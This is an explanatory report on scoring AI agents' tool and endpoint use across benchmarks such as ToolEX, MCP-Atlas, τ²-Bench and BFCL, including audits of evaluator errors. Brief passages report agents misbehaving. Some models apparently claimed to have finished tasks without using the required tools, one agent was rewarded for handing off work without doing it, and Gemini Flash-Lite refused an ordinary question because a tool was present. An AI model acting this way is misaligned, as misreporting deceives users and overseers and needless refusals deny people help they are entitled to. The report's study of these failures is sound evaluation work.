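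However, the way ToolEX selects candidates could also explain part of this. A tool can become a substitute only if Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranks it among the first 20 for a small request. That may favour the Qwen3 models, which gained 7.5 to 8.5 points, compared with 4.6 to 6.3 for the other five general models. Since the Tool-Embed models are compared with Qwen3 models, any such advantage would make the benefit of training look smaller. Collecting candidates from several unrelated search models would reduce this bias.

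The same bias weakens another piece of evidence. For queries with a substitute, Qwen3-Embedding-4B placed the highest-ranked substitute in its top ten 79.4% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the original target and 9.2% for a random wrong tool. But this model had already ranked the substitutes highly. Candidates that GPT-4o-mini had rejected would be a better comparison than random tools.

The reduction also varies between catalogues. Zhu and colleagues applied ToolEX to SkillRet, a benchmark for finding longer documents that describe skills for agents. A trained model's lead over a general one fell from 24.4 points with the original scoring to 21.0 with ToolEX, a reduction of only about 14%.

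### How reliable the substitutes are

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ToolEX evaluates tools from their descriptions without running them, so some substitutes may not work. They checked only some of the labels by hand. They describe best-match scoring as more optimistic than other ways of using several target sets, and note that the method still needs testing on other collections of tools.

The description of the third stage also requires tools that depend on each other to come from the same platform, because an identifier from one service usually doesn't work in another. But the published prompt instructs Claude to assume, without checking, that such values pass between tools. If the researchers used that prompt, ToolEX could have accepted a combination that finds Ana Ruiz's patient number in one clinic's system and uses it to book in another's.

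Zhu and colleagues tested the substitutes by giving agents 568 ToolBench tasks and replacing the original tools with combinations from ToolEX. The pass rate was 3.5 to 6.5 points higher than with the original tools. They take this as evidence that many of the substitutes are usable, but an average doesn't show which ones fail. A builder should have people check a random sample of the added combinations and report how many are wrong. The researchers also recommend publishing scores for both the original and the expanded target sets, so readers can see how much the results depend on the substitutes.

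### What the order of calls adds

A target set has no order, so a system that books an appointment and then texts the time gets the same score as one that sends the text first. Scoring the order requires a recorded sequence or a list of which calls depend on which.

TRAJECT-Bench has parallel tasks, in which the calls are independent and can come in any order, and sequential tasks, in which each call uses results from an earlier one. For sequential tasks, an exact match requires the right tools in the right order. The benchmark also measures inclusion, which is the same as recall, and whether the arguments are correct.

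| Exact match | Parallel, direct query | Parallel, indirect query | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% | 43.9% | 82.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 81.5% | 32.1% | 82.1% |

The wording of the query affected these 2025 models far more than whether the calls had to follow an order. One reason may be that when one call depends on another, a system that picks the right tools will usually call them in the right order. For example, it can't look up a hotel's details before it has the hotel's number. Scoring the order is most useful where a wrong order is possible and harmful, as with the clinic's text message.

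A single recorded order can also be too strict. In the clinic, D has to come before S, S and P before A, and A before M. P can therefore come first, second or third, so an answer key with only one order would leave out two correct ones. TRAJECT-Bench largely avoids this because its sequential tasks are simple chains. For tasks with branches, a builder can record the dependencies and check that each call comes after the calls it depends on.

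The tester also needs a rule for extra calls. Exact match penalises every superfluous tool, such as one that lists all airport codes when the user asked only about Zurich. Song and colleagues ignore extra calls when they check the path but count them separately, so a run that succeeds with unnecessary calls is not scored as a failure. On TMDB, their system made an average of 0.55 more calls than the recorded path, and ReAct made 0.76 more.

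### Removing substitutes or giving credit for them

To avoid the problem of substitutes, He and colleagues removed duplicate tools from the catalogue. They used language models and a manual check to keep one tool for each function, so several flight searches, for example, became one. But they kept closely related tools whose parameters differ.

Removing substitute endpoints suits a benchmark that scores exact sequences of calls, because each substitute could add more correct sequences. It is also reasonable for invented services, where duplicate endpoints are often accidents of generation. But without F in the clinic's catalogue, the test can't show whether a system can handle two ways of finding a slot.

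Giving credit is better when the catalogue has to match a real API or a large marketplace. A company that tests an assistant on its own API can't remove endpoints that its users will encounter. Removing all but one of the accepted tools for each request would also drastically change the search in a catalogue like Tool-DE's, where ToolEX accepted an average of 4.2 tools for each small request.

Either way, the builder first has to find the substitutes. If the builder misses one, it stays in the catalogue, and a system that uses it loses marks.

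The builder should remove duplicates before choosing the target sets, because an endpoint that is a substitute for one query may be a target for another. In a SOCBench-D sector, each endpoint has about a 10% chance of being a target for any given query, so over ten queries its chance of being a target at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the target sets already exist, the builder can hide the substitute only for the query it affects. The clinic would keep F in its catalogue for other requests, but a system asked to book Ana Ruiz's appointment would find only D and S.

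## What a score shows about the ability to use tools

A recall of 84% on SOCBench-D means a search returned about five in six of the recorded endpoints. Someone choosing an assistant wants to know whether it will get Ana Ruiz her appointment, which takes several steps beyond the search.

### From the right endpoints to a finished task

Suppose a system has found {P, D, S, A, M} and the clinic has three cardiologists. The system then has to make seven calls, three of them to S.

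| Step | In the clinic | Covered by a score for returned endpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing endpoints | Pick P, D, S, A and M from the catalogue | Yes |
| Filling in arguments | Give next week's dates in the format that S expects | No |
| Passing values between calls | Use the slot number from S in the call to A | No |
| Recovering from errors | Book the next slot if someone has just taken the earliest | No |
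| Stopping | Finish after the text message, not after the booking | No |
| Recognising that no tool is needed | Answer "What does a cardiologist treat?" directly | No, because every query has targets |

If each of the seven calls has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven are right 70% of the time. A system that repairs half of its errors gets all seven right 84% of the time. Two systems that return the same list of endpoints can therefore differ a lot in how many tasks they finish.

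### Filling in the arguments

*Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* separates choosing an endpoint from using it. Its benchmark, WAPIIBench, has 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the tasks and the expected requests from the specifications. The researchers checked them all by hand and fixed 58, about one in seven, so benchmarks that skip this check may contain similar errors.

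The tested model completes a piece of JavaScript that sends a request. A program intercepts the request before it is sent and compares its method, address and arguments with the correct ones. In one version of the test, the model writes the whole request. In the other, the code already contains the correct endpoint, and the model only adds the arguments.

| Model | Right address | Whole request right | Request right when the endpoint is given |
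|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 77% |
| Code Llama 70B | 72% | 30% | 40% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 60% | 26% | 25% |
| Code Llama 13B | 58% | 8% | 12% |

StarCoder2 and the smaller Code Llama found the right address about equally often, but StarCoder2 wrote three times as many correct requests. A benchmark that scored only the address would have given them about the same score. The difference is partly due to argument values. When the smaller Code Llama picked a correct argument name, it gave the right value only 57% of the time, compared with 79% for StarCoder2.

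These failure rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and they had to work from memory, whereas an agent normally has the tool's description. Between 14% and 39% of the addresses the open models wrote didn't exist in the API, a mistake that a list of tools mostly prevents. The tasks are also easier than the clinic's in one respect, since each needs a single request and the test doesn't check what the code does with the response.

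### Passing values, recovering from errors and stopping

GPT-5 was weak at passing values on FuncBenchGen's invented functions, where most of its faulty calls used values it had not yet obtained. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests the later steps with real tools. It has 1,000 human-written tasks on 36 MCP servers with 220 tools, and a typical task takes three to six calls. The tested model sees 10 to 25 tools per task, including 5 to 10 plausible distractors.

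Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, sorted the failed tasks by cause. These are the four most common patterns, averaged over the tested models:

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The model called no tool | 36.0% |
| It started correctly but stopped early | 25.8% |
| It called the right tool with wrong arguments | 14.2% |
| It drew a wrong conclusion from correct steps | 8.5% |

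Picking the wrong tool is only one of the causes that make up the remaining 15.5%. It would probably account for more failures if the models had to search hundreds of tools, and the averages include models that are now old. Still, in most of these failures the models had already been shown the right tools, so a better search would not have helped.

In one task, the user wants the abstract of a paper on advertising and the date and location of the company's most engaging campaign. GLM 4.5 found the abstract but looked for the campaign in a knowledge graph that held only construction companies, then suggested that the user check the advertising database. GPT-5 found the campaign in that database, which was in Notion, a note-taking service.

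Error recovery depends on the harness as well as the model. A model that stops after a timeout can score higher in a harness that retries for it. In April 2026, Scale AI added automatic retries for temporary tool errors and replaced its 20-turn limit with a 100-call limit, then rescored every model on the leaderboard.

Sometimes a model should stop before making its first call. *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with invented services that have rules. For instance, one user asks for a dental appointment at 4:10, but the service takes bookings only on the hour and half-hour. Another wants to send money to Minji and has several contacts with that name. In both cases, the model should point out the problem or ask a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score of 16 models for planning in English (0.85), but the third-lowest for deciding whether to call (0.72).

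### When no tool is needed

A search that always returns 20 endpoints returns them even for a question that needs none. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, measured how an unneeded tool affects a model's answers. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten domains, each with one tool. In the weather domain, one question needs the tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?"), and its partner doesn't ("Which atmospheric layer contains most weather?"). Six models answered the questions that don't need the tool, both with and without it available.

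| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool available | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | |

Llama often failed because it called the tool, while Flash-Lite failed even though it rarely did. Without the tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but with the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Flash-Lite would score 92% on a test that checks only whether a model avoids calling an irrelevant tool, although it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions.

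When the conversation already included a successful tool call, the models recovered 410 of the 1,056 answers they had lost when the tool became available, but they lost another 232.

Paturi and colleagues then added a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit what the model may answer. This raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0%. On questions that did need the tool, the effect varied by model. Llama improved from 35.0% to 87.2%, while GPT-OSS used the tool less often (72.4%, down from 94.4%) and gave fewer correct answers.

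Each model answered each question only once per condition, and a Gemini model judged the answers. Neither limitation is likely to explain a 76-point drop. It is less clear whether the effect persists in newer models, or with 20 tools instead of one. A benchmark builder can test this by adding queries with an empty target set and scoring the answers instead of recall.

### Scoring the outcome instead

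Scoring by outcome covers all the steps at once and gives full credit for substitutes.

| What the system does | Recall against {P, D, S, A, M} | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uses F in place of D and S, and does everything else correctly | 60% | Success |
| Calls all five endpoints but books for the wrong Ana Ruiz | 100% | Failure |
| Does everything correctly but also texts another patient | 100% | Depends on what the tester checks |

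The last row shows why outcome scoring is hard to get right. If the tester checks only Ana Ruiz's appointment and text message, the system passes despite the stray message. If the tester requires the clinic's whole database to match a stored copy, the system fails, but so does a system that adds a harmless note to the booking.

A language model that judges the outcome may see only what the system says about it. MCP-Atlas splits the correct answer into separate claims, and a judge compares each with the system's final answer without seeing the tool calls. If the clinic used this method, a system could pass by writing that it had sent the text, much as some models appeared to complete tasks without using the required tools. A task passes with 75% of the points, so an answer can also pass with one claim in four completely wrong.

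### An audit of four benchmarks

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared the official verdicts of four benchmarks with those of human experts. BFCL v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, checks calls and the state of a simulator against stored answers. τ²-Bench has an agent serve a simulated customer, then checks the database and what the agent told the customer. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas use models as judges. Three experts spent 89 hours reading the full traces, about 11 minutes per task.

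| Benchmark | Tasks | Disagreements | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

Both kinds of scoring made errors. In BFCL, some runs were marked as failures because of a punctuation mark or a field unrelated to the request. On τ²-Bench, the evaluator wrongly failed eight tasks and wrongly passed three. These errors partly cancelled, leaving the agent's score about 4.5 points too low.

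The total of 18.5% depends on how many tasks the researchers took from each benchmark, so the separate rates are more useful, though they are also rough. For MCP-Atlas, the 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9% to 22.1%. Each benchmark's rate comes from a single agent, either Kimi K2.6 or MiniMax-M2.7, and another agent might trigger different errors. Vaghasiya and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 89 MCP-Atlas tasks, and if they favoured tasks that looked suspicious, the rate is too high.

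Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, provides independent evidence of similar faults. It lists answer keys that break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling flights that the policy forbids cancelling. It also lists ambiguous tasks and tasks that are impossible because their dates have passed.

### A rejected answer and a rewarded refusal

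In one τ²-Bench task, a customer wants to cancel two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost in total. Two reservations remain, at $402 and $306. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the expected state and gave the total as $708. It failed because its reply didn't contain "1628", a figure that includes flights the customer was cancelling.

The experts were right to overrule this verdict. However, Vaghasiya and colleagues list the case under the benchmark's shop tasks, although flight reservations belong to its airline tasks. This raises a small doubt about the audit's record-keeping.

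In another task, a customer asks to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool, and the benchmark passed it because the database was unchanged, which was the expected result. The researchers count this as rewarding the agent for doing nothing.

This case is less clear than the first. An unchanged database can match the expected state only if the answer key contains no returns either. The key may be wrong, or the shop's policy may not have allowed the returns, in which case a transfer could be the right response. The audit doesn't report the policy. Either way, a tester can measure the problem by running an agent that does nothing and publishing its score as a baseline.

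### The same test, 23 times

Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% (55 of 95 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The variation between runs comes from both the agent and the evaluation, as the researchers acknowledge. The agent acted differently from run to run, and a model wrote new criteria for every task in every run before a judge applied them. Separating the two effects would require scoring the same stored traces repeatedly.

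Chance in individual tasks may not explain all of the variation between runs. If every task independently had a 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points, and it would be lower if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard. The observed standard deviation is higher, possibly because something affected many tasks in a run at once, such as a service outage, but 23 runs are too few to be sure.

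With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two single runs have to differ by about 15 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten runs per model, the averages have to differ by only about 4.7 points.

### The auditors' own benchmark

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose a replacement, Tool-Veritas. A program first checks facts, such as whether a file or a calendar entry exists. A judging model then rates only qualities like the clarity of the reply, and its rating can't override a failed check. The benchmark also records whether the agent succeeded at once or after correcting a failed call.

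Across 70 tasks and six models, the evaluator's verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and it was too strict in the other 19. This looks much better than the four audited benchmarks, but the tasks were easier. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them 87% of the time. By the experts' count, GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, completed 64 of the 70 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 66. The design is sensible, but it still needs testing on tasks where agents often fail, preferably by people who didn't build it.

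### What current models score

In late October 2026, the top three models on Scale AI's MCP-Atlas leaderboard were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 (88.1%), Claude Fable 5.1 (87.2%) and Claude Opus 5 (85.8%). Each score has a margin of about two points either way, so their order could be due to chance. The leaderboard still separates strong models from weak ones, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 81.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 40.2%. The leaderboard had no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 models, the first of which came out in early September.

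The test may have little room left to distinguish the strongest models. Muse Spark 1.1 failed about 12% of the tasks, and the audit found wrong verdicts on 13.5% of a sample. The audit used another model and doesn't show whether the wrong verdicts were passes or failures, but some of Muse Spark 1.1's failures may be evaluator errors.

Scores from different sources aren't interchangeable. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* page lists Kimi K3 at 84.2% in the model maker's own test, which used the public half of the tasks and a different judge. Scale AI's figure for Kimi K3 on all 1,000 tasks is 82.3%. The public half seems easier, since 19 of the 20 models in Scale AI's comparison scored higher on it than on the full set. GPT-5.4 got 75.4% on the public half and 70.6% overall, which implies 65.8% on the private half. Memorization probably isn't the main reason, because o3-pro, which is older than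 the benchmark, shows a similar gap.

τ²-Bench no longer separates the best models in its telecom domain. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page has Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, and both models are several versions old. Its successor, τ³-Bench, leaves more room. The highest score on LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* page in mid-2026 was 72.9%, by Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but only four models had results.

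A τ-bench score is ambiguous without its domain, which matters as much as the version. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench* page, Aleph Alpha reported four scores for its model Kolibri-1 in October 2026: 94.7% on telecom, 76.7% on airline, 69.9% on retail and 38.1% on τ³-Bench's banking tasks.

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the page where Artificial Analysis explains how it ranks models, now lists the telecom and banking tests as legacy evaluations. In September 2026 the company replaced the banking test with AutomationBench-AA, according to a post archived by The Code. The new test has 657 business workflows in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Salesforce. An agent gets no credit for a task if it breaks a rule while doing it, so stray actions like the extra text message can count against it. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had upgraded the models that grade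 its tests, and scores rose slightly although the tested models were the same.

It is unclear whether BFCL v4 can still distinguish between frontier models. MiniMax-M2.7 passed 25 of 50 multi-turn tasks in the audit, but the sample is small, and experts disagreed with a fifth of the benchmark's verdicts.

High scores on such tests don't yet mean that a model can work reliably. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

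### Whether endpoint scores predict completed tasks

The most useful evidence for a benchmark like SOCBench-D would be a study that gave many systems the same tasks, scored the endpoints they chose and counted the tasks they finished. No such study seems to exist. Song and colleagues measured both endpoint choice and task completion on RestBench, but for only a few methods. The endpoint score was sometimes higher than the completion rate and sometimes lower.

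The closest work is by Ahn and colleagues, who scored 16 models separately on planning, on deciding whether to call a tool and on making the calls, then calculated how these scores correlate. The planning score includes choosing a specialist model for each step, which resembles choosing an endpoint.

| Correlation between | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and making calls | 0.92 | 0.78 |
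| Deciding whether to call and making calls | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Planning and deciding whether to call | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The correlation of 0.92 depends heavily on one model, EXAONE-4.0-32B, which scored 0.06 for planning while all the others scored at least 0.46. Without it, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.67.

Ahn and colleagues start each step of their test from a correct history, so an early mistake can't affect later steps. They expect success rates to be lower without this help, and they didn't measure whether a model could finish a whole task. Their results suggest that models that are good at one part of tool use tend to be good at the others, but with too many exceptions to judge overall ability from one part.

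A builder could run the missing study with an imitation service like the one described for the clinic. The same runs would give both an endpoint score and an outcome for every task. Comparing systems that use the same model but different search methods would show how much improving retrieval helps, separately from the model's general ability.

### A checklist for reading a reported score

Agent scores often come with too little information to interpret them. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that companies publish results with few details about the harness, prompts, tools and sampling. To interpret a score for finding endpoints, readers need further details, which the last column gives for SOCBench-D.

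| Question | Why it matters | SOCBench-D |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the catalogue? | Finding five endpoints among 50 is easier than among 500, especially if few are similar. | 50 endpoints per sector, from five invented services |
| Where do the queries come from? | A writer who has seen the specification may repeat its wording and give the endpoints away. | A model that had the specification and the targets |
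| Who checked that the targets are necessary? | An unmeasured judge leaves an unknown number of wrong answer keys. | An unnamed model, with no reported human check |
| Do substitutes get credit? | If not, correct answers lose marks, and comparisons can change, as they did on ToolEq. | No, each query has one target set |
| How many runs are behind the score? | Small differences between single runs may be chance. | Five generated versions with 110 queries each |
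| What would chance achieve? | A long list finds many targets by luck. | 40% recall for 20 random endpoints |

A score can look more or less impressive when compared with chance. Plain retrieval's recall with 20 endpoints is 84%, while random picking would reach 40%. Plain retrieval therefore gains 44 of the 60 points possible above chance, or about 73%.
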